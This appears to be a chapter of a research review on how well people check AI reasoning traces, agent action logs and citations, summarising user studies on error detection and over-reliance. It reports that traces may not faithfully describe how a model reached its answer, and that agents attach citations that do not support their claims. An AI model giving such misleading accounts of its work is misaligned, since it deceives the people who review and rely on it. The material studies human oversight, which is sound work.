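*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer, in words or as a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but did not raise confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After the explanation, confidence rose to 3.81, while accuracy was 48.8%. The explanation always came last, though, and people may grow more confident the longer they spend on a puzzle.

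People who say they read critically don't seem to judge their own performance more accurately. In the LSAT experiment, participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.18). A reviewer who says they went through an agent's reasoning carefully may therefore be giving only weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake.

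### Can people follow it?

Length is the most obvious obstacle to reviewing a reasoning trace. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, nine experienced users of reasoning models reviewed a faulty trace to find the errors and their causes. Several called it too long and wanted a summary. Others could not connect premises to conclusions when the model changed direction or went back to correct itself. The 13 traces the researchers later annotated contained 2,030 sentences, about 156 each.

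Software can point to suspicious sentences, but so far readers have to separate the real errors from many false alarms. Chen and colleagues built a tool that combines web searches with formal logic checks. In their test, it found about 80% of the sentences with errors, but about 70% of the sentences it flagged contained no error.

Short traces can be hard to follow too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning traces that averaged fewer than four steps. They asked which step led most directly to the answer and which one supplied an important supporting fact, rule or check. Depending on the format, participants scored 0.11 to 0.37 on the first question and 0.05 to 0.48 on the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers who can't tell which step a conclusion depends on will have trouble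 deciding where to check.

### Do people notice errors?

Lim and colleagues also planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces. They compared six formats, all generated by GPT-5:

| Format | People who preferred it overall | Planted errors located | Sound traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with little or no working | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
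| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning was the best on both measures. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that supported critical evaluation. It helped them locate errors but also led to the most false alarms.

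The false-alarm rates are based on few judgements. With 50 participants, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is roughly the difference between two false alarms and five. The gap in locating errors is much larger, but the mix of problems differed somewhat between formats, because only two of them included planted errors of factual knowledge. Participants also knew to look for errors and had only a few short steps to check. A lawyer reading an agent's memo isn't told to look for errors, and real traces are far longer, so a detection rate of 95% is probably close to the best case.

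Some errors are much harder to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people online and showed each of them a scenario made up of a picture and a short text. Each person then read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in the scenario was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had planted one of three kinds of error in the rest.

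| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing an important step | 39.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% |

Contradictions and inventions appear in the text, but a reader can notice a missing step only by knowing what should have been there. Missing steps were also the most common error in untampered reasoning from six AI models. Some may have been harmless, since people often leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

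Bayes' rule gives the value of such a reader's verdict. Suppose that one in ten traces lacks an important step and the rest are sound. If the reader reports an error, the chance that a step is missing rises from 10% to

(0.394 × 0.1) ÷ (0.394 × 0.1 + 0.155 × 0.9) = 22%

A professional who reads the reasoning and finds nothing wrong has learned very little about whether something is missing, because the chance of an omission falls only to about 7%. The same calculation for contradictions gives 33% and 4%.

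People who missed a planted error agreed with the AI's verdict and trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. People who caught the error gave much lower ratings, with trust at 1.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.12 among those who missed it. Catching an error may lower trust, but people who already disagree with a verdict may also look harder for mistakes.

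Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, adding cautious words like "might" or confident ones like "definitely" without changing the steps. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the cautious versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include sound reasoning, for which fewer error reports are an improvement, but tone had the largest effect when steps were missing. Readers also can't look up the answer to a moral judgement, so tone may matter less for questions that a fact can settle.

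### Does an error mean that the answer is wrong?

Reasoning models often make mistakes and then fix them. In one arithmetic trace that Chen and colleagues describe, the model reached an impossible digit, went back, and corrected several earlier steps. Readers who reject every answer with a faulty step in its trace will therefore reject some correct answers. A trace can also look sound when the answer is wrong, particularly if the trace doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached the answer.

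A faulty step is more informative if the final answer depends on it. Readers have good reason to reject a total if the model used an uncorrected arithmetic slip to calculate it, but not if the slip was in an approach the model abandoned. They have to follow the structure of the trace to know which kind of slip they have found, so the fourth premise is hard to use when the second fails.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

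*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence from professionals. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience diagnosed the same 20 cases, making 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

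The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a model that was already old by the time of the experiment, in one of three formats:

- *Plain output* gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- *Differential diagnosis* listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- *Chain of thought* gave one diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale, about 190 words long.

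| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges show separate results for correct and incorrect explanations. Only the chain-of-thought group was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. Its accuracy was 7.2 points higher than the plain-output group's (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the differential-diagnosis group's (3.2 to 16.3).

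Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors see when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis, but not when it is compared with output that has hardly any explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with hardly any explanation (25% to 31%), and they followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning. It seems to have reduced under-reliance and left over-reliance about the same.

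GPT-4 also diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly in the chain-of-thought format than in the plain format. If nine in ten radiologists follow a correct diagnosis, that extra case could raise a group's accuracy by as much as 4.5 points, which is more than half of the 7.2-point gain.

To separate the two effects, the researchers first adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and chain of thought still had a significant advantage. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists scored 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with differential diagnosis and 89.6% with plain output. However, this analysis leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and scores this high leave little room for improvement. Chain of thought probably didn't harm the radiologists'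 judgement, but it is unclear how much it helped beyond the better advice that came with it.

The rates for wrong diagnoses come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with chain of thought, five with plain output and seven with differential diagnosis, so the groups weren't responding to the same errors. Even so, the gap between 30% and 63% to 80% is large. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases the list included the right diagnosis, ranked below a wrong one. Radiologists may also have taken the ranking as a sign of how likely each diagnosis was.

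The experiment also suggests that flawed reasoning makes a wrong answer more likely but often accompanies a right one. In the chain-of-thought format, all four wrong diagnoses came with an incorrect explanation, but the group sizes and percentages imply that about eight of the 16 right diagnoses did too. On that estimate, about a third of the diagnoses with a flawed explanation were wrong (4 of 12), compared with a fifth of all diagnoses. A flaw was a reason to look again, but rejecting every diagnosis that had one would have thrown out about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The radiologists followed 94% of the right diagnoses that had incorrect explanations, either because they missed the flaws or because the images persuaded them that the diagnosis was right anyway.

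### Why experts may gain more

A radiologist can check many steps of an explanation against the scan, for example by looking at the left kidney if the reasoning mentions a mass there. Someone without medical training can judge only whether each step seems to follow from the last, and a language model can write a coherent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

The rule for when to check, p × d × L > c, reflects the same difference. For an expert with the evidence at hand, a step-by-step explanation reduces the effort of checking, c, by showing where to look, and raises the chance of catching an error, d. For a lay reader, it may do neither, but it still takes time to read and can raise confidence.

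Professional training alone doesn't guarantee this advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 suggested a verdict, which was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also gave written reasons.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% |
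| Lay people wrong when the AI was wrong | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Tutors wrong when the AI was right | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Lay people wrong when the AI was right | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Tutors' overall accuracy | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| Lay people's overall accuracy | 74.2% | 74.8% |

Across the experiment, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance, reduced under-reliance and had no significant effect on accuracy. When they saw only the AI's verdict, tutors resisted its errors significantly better than lay people did. When the AI gave written reasons and nothing else, the difference was no longer significant. Tutors also took longer, about 10 seconds per judgement instead of 6.

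Whether such a shift helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Written reasons cut the tutors' errors by 5 percentage points when the AI was right and added 9 when it was wrong. They therefore raise overall accuracy as long as the AI is wrong in less than about 36% of cases (5 ÷ (5 + 9)). Most good agents would be wrong less often than that, but the tutors' accuracy would rise because they deferred more, and they would catch fewer of the agent's mistakes.

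Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, no better than lay people, who judged 71.4% correctly. Whether praise is effective is also partly a matter of opinion, and the tutors had nothing like a scan to check the reasons against. Readers' ability to check the particular steps in front of them seems to be what matters.

On that view, lay people should also benefit when they have all the information they need. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions, which contain all the facts needed to answer them. The AI was right on six. The 20 people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation scored 72.5%, while the 20 who saw only the answer scored 48.5%. As one would expect from a useful disclosure, the group with explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and found the correct answer more often when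 it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). People shown explanations written by human experts scored lower than those shown the AI's, at 55.5% overall.

The summaries in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues did not produce a similar gain, although the questions were similar. One reason may be that their participants already did better than the AI when they saw only its answer (62% against 50%), while Cohen's did worse than the AI (48.5% against 60%) and had more room to improve. An explanation written to justify an answer may also be easier to check than a summary of how a model worked. Cohen's experiment had only 20 people per group, so its result needs repeating.

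Checkable steps may therefore explain the difference between the studies, but no study tested this by giving the same steps to people who could check them and people who couldn't. If being able to check the steps does matter, an AI agent's trace will often be harder to use than the radiologists' explanations, which referred to images the radiologists had in front of them. An agent's trace may refer to a search result, database entry or spreadsheet that the reader has never seen, and then even an expert can judge only whether the step sounds right.

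## Action logs and tool-call records

An action log records an agent's tool calls, including the exact instructions sent to each tool, and their results, often with short comments by the model in between. When the agent's reasoning mentions a database entry that the reader hasn't seen, the reader can find it in the log. Ordinary software usually writes the tool-call entries as the calls happen, so they are less likely to be wrong than the model's own account, though the model's comments in the log can still misstate events.

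An invented example shows what reading a log involves. An analyst asks an agent how much a company billed its European customers in 2025. The agent makes six tool calls and answers €18.6 million.

| Call | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the tables in the company's database | Customers, invoices, exchange rates |
| 2 | Looked up the columns of the invoice table | Number, customer, date, amount, currency, status (paid, open or overdue) |
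| 3 | Fetched all customers in Europe | 96 customers |
| 4 | Fetched those customers' 2025 invoices with the status "paid" | 412 invoices |
| 5 | Converted the amounts to euros and added them up | 18,604,210 |
| 6 | Wrote the total into a report | File saved |

The mistake is in call 4. The analyst asked what the company had billed, but the filter dropped every unpaid invoice. With those included, the total is €23.1 million. No call failed, the arithmetic is right, and an analyst might well have taken the same steps. Nothing in the log contradicts the answer, because the missing invoices never appear in it. To find the error, the analyst has to compare one word in call 4 with the original question. Noticing in call 2 that invoices can have other statuses also helps.

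Real errors can be just as small. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for long tasks. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another said that a single wrong "if" statement had invalidated a whole experiment, and that they caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

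### Debugging an agent and judging its work

Developers read logs to repair the agent. They usually know that something went wrong, and they look for failed calls, retries and error messages to find out where. A professional who reads a log to decide whether to use one result doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

Error messages are a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. The wrong filter in the invoice example produced none, and an agent that hits several errors may recover from all of them. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of agents that build financial models, reports that tool errors were frequent but that the agents usually still finished the model.

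Most software for reading logs serves developers, as Zhang, Hwang and Nam note in *HANSEL* (2026). *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a tool that lets developers pause an agent's run, step through it and edit it. *DiLLS* (2026) presents one that summarises logs in layers, so that developers can diagnose failures in systems with several agents.

Such tools can make a log easier to search without making the result easier to judge. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as how an agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with a new interface and 145 with a standard log viewer. But an analyst could answer every such question about the invoice run without noticing the filter.

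### Long logs and overload

Six tool calls would be a short run. The agents in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* made 23,186 calls in 1,152 runs, or about 20 per run. *AgentStepper* cites research in which different agents averaged between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens per run, or roughly 17,000 to 900,000 words. Some of those tokens may be text passed to the model again at each step, but even 17,000 words would take more than an hour to read.

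Most steps in a log aren't needed to check the agent's answer. Zhang and colleagues went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a reader would need in order to check the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. In the rest, the agent loaded pages, scrolled, retried failed actions or followed searches it later abandoned. The marking took about 20 hours, or 12 minutes per run, which is longer than many of the tasks would take by hand.

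People read these records selectively. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Selective reading is sensible when time is short, but it works badly if the reader can't tell which steps matter. If one of 20 calls contains an error, someone who opens 5 at random has a 25% chance of opening that call, and must then recognise the error.

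### What people miss in a standard log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people check agents' actions. Its three studies all used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI's standard display shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

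The researchers began by watching people use the standard display. Participants ran three tasks at the same time, and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again if they noticed a problem. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, the results were:

| Task | Attempts completed | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 9 | 1 |
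| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the aquarium task, the agent often failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants. Three noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to "just trust it."

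The one pizza order that went wrong had a different cause. The participant believed the log, which showed that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two.

These counts show that errors often remained when a full log was available, but not that the log was the cause, because nobody did the tasks with a different display or with none. The participants were also handling three tasks at once, although many said they would want to use such an agent this way.

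### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested three ways of condensing the log. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text that linked each claim or action to a screenshot. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. Participants returned to a finished task and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. They could always consult the full log beside the summary.

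| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's process as their reason, and six of the 12 participants did so at least once. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Others cited evidence without having established that it supported the answer.

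Such a judgement can be correct and still reveal little about the result. An agent can search the right website, apply sensible criteria in a sensible order and still misread one number. A flowchart makes this kind of error especially hard to see because it shows the plan but not how the agent carried it out. In the invoice example, call 4 might become a box labelled "Get 2025 invoices", which omits the word "paid".

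Bayes' rule shows how little reassurance a reasonable process provides. Suppose that 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 85% of runs with wrong ones. If the process looks reasonable, the chance that the answer is wrong is

(0.85 × 0.1) ÷ (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 9%

The reader learns almost nothing from a process that looks reasonable, so it is a poor reason to stop checking. If the process looks odd, however, the chance of an error rises to 25%, which is a good reason to look closer. Participants did look closer in such cases, and one correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which was one of the criteria.

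The specification may have worked better because it directed people to the requirements the answer had to meet. It also stated assumptions, which several participants praised and two used to find errors. But some found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done, and they opened the full log more often with the specification (eight times) than with the flowchart (four) or the citations (two). Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the log, or from the extra two minutes.

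The ranking of the three summaries is tentative. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Even if every judgement were independent, a rough 95% interval for the gap between the flowchart and the specification would run from −2 to 54 percentage points. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The scoring differed too, because "Impossible to confirm" counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

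On average, participants liked the full log least of the four displays, but those the researchers asked ranked it best for checking an answer, because of its detail.

### A checklist linked to the log

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the agent had found that the answer broke it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and highlighted the matching part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

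The researchers report *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
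| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, as calculated from the published averages. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the standard display and none with the new interface. So the new interface may have helped people accept good work and find errors sooner, but it did not lead them to find more errors.

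The new interface made reviewers more confident, especially when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 4.82 when they had missed an error and 4.23 when they had caught one. With the standard display, the two figures were almost equal (3.64 and 3.54). A reviewer's confidence would not have helped a colleague tell whether the reviewer had missed an error with either display, and with the new interface it might have misled them.

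The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met received a green tick. One participant accepted answers because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

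With 12 people, the intervals are wide enough to include a real improvement or a real decline in accuracy. Web access may also have narrowed the gap between the displays, since many participants redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work, where the display might matter more.

### Physicians and visible tool use

Professionals seem to like seeing what an agent did. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three US physicians reviewed 315 cases, each with at least one image, from medical examinations, textbooks and similar sources. They compared traces from OpenAI's o3 model with and without access to tools such as literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators, and preferred the tool-using trace in 265 cases (84%). The researchers chose o3, an older model, because newer ones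 no longer showed users each tool call.

A tool record can help a doctor judge an unexpected recommendation. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it also began with adenosine, but then searched the guidelines, found a warning against using the drug in patients like her and switched to verapamil. A doctor who saw only "verapamil" might have overruled it in favour of the standard drug. The search result gave the doctor a specific reason not to that they could look up.

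When the physicians preferred the tool-using trace, the main reason was that the model had cited literature or guidelines (45% of cases). Other reasons were that it had pointed to the relevant part of an image (26%) or corrected its own mistakes (25%). When they rejected the trace, the most common reason was that repetitive searching and self-criticism made it long and disjointed (21 of 50 cases).

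However, preferring one trace over another is not the same as relying on it appropriately. The tool-using model gave the right answer in only 34.9% of cases, or about 110, so at least 155 of the 265 cases in which physicians preferred its trace ended in a wrong answer. The physicians could still have been right to prefer those traces, since the better of two traces can end in a mistake, but their preference does not show whether they would have caught the mistake.

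Yan and colleagues also asked the physicians to rank three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The third model, GPT-4o, answered without a reasoning trace. The researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance and a right answer ranked second or third as aversion.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (calculated from the published rates) | 110 of 315 | 70 of 315 |
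| Answers ranked first | 154 | 101 |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Right answers not ranked first ("aversion") | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The over-reliance rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers report a significant advantage for the tool-using model only when they add over-reliance and aversion errors together, and most of that advantage comes from fewer aversion errors.

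Both measures also partly reflect the ranking format. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so when all three models were wrong, one of them still counted as over-relied on. A physician who ranked the answers at random would show 33% over-reliance. When two models were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as a case of aversion. That probably explains much of the 52.9%, because a right answer from the model without tools was often ranked against a right answer from the model with tools.

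The tools improved the model's answers as well as the record of its actions, which makes the record's effect on physicians' rankings even harder to judge. The tool-using model was right in about 40 more cases (110 against 70), so physicians had good reason to rank it higher even if they ignored the record. To isolate the record's effect, researchers would have to show two groups of physicians the same answers, one group with the tool calls and one without, and compare how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

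### Replaying the evidence

HANSEL, a system from Zhang and colleagues, turns the relevant steps of an agent's log into web pages that the reader can use. A language model first selects the pages that the agent relied on for its answer and the passages or settings that mattered on each one. HANSEL then opens the live pages and repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, so that the reader sees each page much as the agent left it, with the relevant parts highlighted in red.

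In one example, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applied the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park, a separate city. With HANSEL, the user sees the wrong location highlighted in the search box and can correct it there, keeping the other settings. An ordinary link might have opened the site's home page, and the user would have had to repeat the search to spot the mistake.

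Across the 96 runs that the researchers had marked by hand, HANSEL cut the number of pages from 497 to 227 and included 86% of those a reader needed. A reader who looked only at the selection would have no direct sign that the other 14% were missing. An empty selection can still be informative. In one run, HANSEL selected no pages because the agent had answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from its general knowledge.

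Fourteen people, mostly with university backgrounds in computing, business or law, then checked eight answers each, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a display with the agent's answer and links to its sources for the other four. Both displays included the step-by-step log. Participants could accept the agent's answer or submit their own.

| | Links and log | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
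| Time for tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Final answer correct, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Final answer correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Final answer correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time savings were significant, and participants reported less effort. The difference in accuracy was not significant. When the agent was wrong, participants gave 19 correct final answers out of 28, compared with 17. Confidence rose sharply, as it had with the linked checklist. Some participants used the pages to start their own investigation, but others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer.

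In the rule for when to check, p × d × L > c, HANSEL reduced c, the time a check takes, by about a fifth, but may have left d, the chance of catching an error, almost unchanged. A professional who uses the saved time to check five answers instead of four will still catch more errors overall. If higher confidence leads them to check less often, the gain could disappear.

The conditions favoured careful work. A researcher watched each session and had asked participants to submit correct answers, and the tasks were everyday ones such as comparing prices. A lawyer or doctor would bring more knowledge to the evidence but would often have a much longer run to examine.

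### Overview first, details on demand

HANSEL and the linked checklist both show a short overview and let the reader open the full record behind any part of it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for this, and it avoids choosing one level of detail for everyone. The difficulty is deciding what to include in the overview, since readers may never open what it leaves out.

Atlas, a system by Suh and colleagues, gives an overview of an agent's run as a tree, with the research question at the root and branches for the options the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Clicking on a branch opens the agent's recorded reasons and the files it produced. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. The average run lasted 84 minutes, produced 170 papers, experiments and other items,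 and contained 28 options the agent had not pursued.

The ordinary workspace recorded the same abandoned options in its chat log, but participants struggled to find them. With Atlas, the median rating for how well they understood the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0, and perceived workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Suh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary log contained the necessary information but was hard to read. They measured participants' perceptions but did not test whether participants caught more errors. The results for HANSEL and the linked checklist are a reason not to assume that better ratings mean more errors caught.

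Six of the participants used Atlas for their own work for about a week, and it exposed at least one serious error. A researcher believed from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

### Checks that can reveal the error

A reader who opens the right part of a log must still check it in a way that would expose a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people who completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

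Participants fixed the defect in 28 tasks and missed it in 43. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the supplied tests, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. But in 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

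One defect made the code ignore refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, repeating call 4 without the word "paid" reveals the error in the invoice example, but adding up the 412 invoices again only gives the same wrong total.

A log records the exact filter, which makes the second check possible, but the reader still has to understand why that filter matters. Skill in the subject seems to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

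## Citations and source passages

A citation links one claim in an agent's answer to its source document, so the reader should not have to search for the relevant entry as they would in an action log.

Agents can offer this evidence in three forms. Suppose an agent reads a news article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, and reports that feeding its predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used this claim in an experiment described below.

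- A *link* leads to the article. The reader has to open it, find the relevant part and compare it with the claim.
- A *retrieved passage* is text copied from the article, such as the paragraph with the two percentages. The reader only has to make the comparison.
- *Claimed support* is a model's statement that the article backs the claim, often with reasons. The model has made the comparison, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it.

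Software can confirm that a link works, or that a passage appears word for word in the source. These checks can't show whether the source supports the claim, because that depends on what both mean. The citation number after a sentence in an AI answer is only a link, but many readers will also take it as a sign that the source supports the sentence.

### How a real source can fail to support a claim

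A reader can catch an invented quotation, like the one in the Pinsent Masons letter, by looking it up. A real source on the right subject that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, as when a lawyer cites an actual judgment for a point the court did not decide. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into types. A sentence may stretch a finding about Twitter to all social media, change a number, or make two claims when the source backs only one. People make these errors too. The paper cites a review of the medical literature that put the rate of faulty citations at about 25%.

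AI agents seem to do no better, and their citations usually look sound. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Newer models may do better.

Longer searches made the problem worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%, so a reader who checked only that the links worked and the pages were relevant would not have noticed the decline.

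Requiring exact quotations guards against invented quotes, but a more common error is that a genuine quote doesn't fully support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to attach a verbatim quote from a medical guideline to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% and partially supported nearly all the others. For example, a quote might cover the drug that a claim recommends but not the dose.

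When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. So the guideline fully supported most of the claims that the model's original quotes did not. A reader who sees only the original quotes can't tell these claims from the ones that go beyond the guideline.

Citations can also reveal little about whether the whole answer is right. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for about 3,500 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the cited statements they could check. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

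Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on physicians' marking criteria, and overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with citations. This may be because the model answers from memory and attaches sources afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*.

### Whether readers open the source

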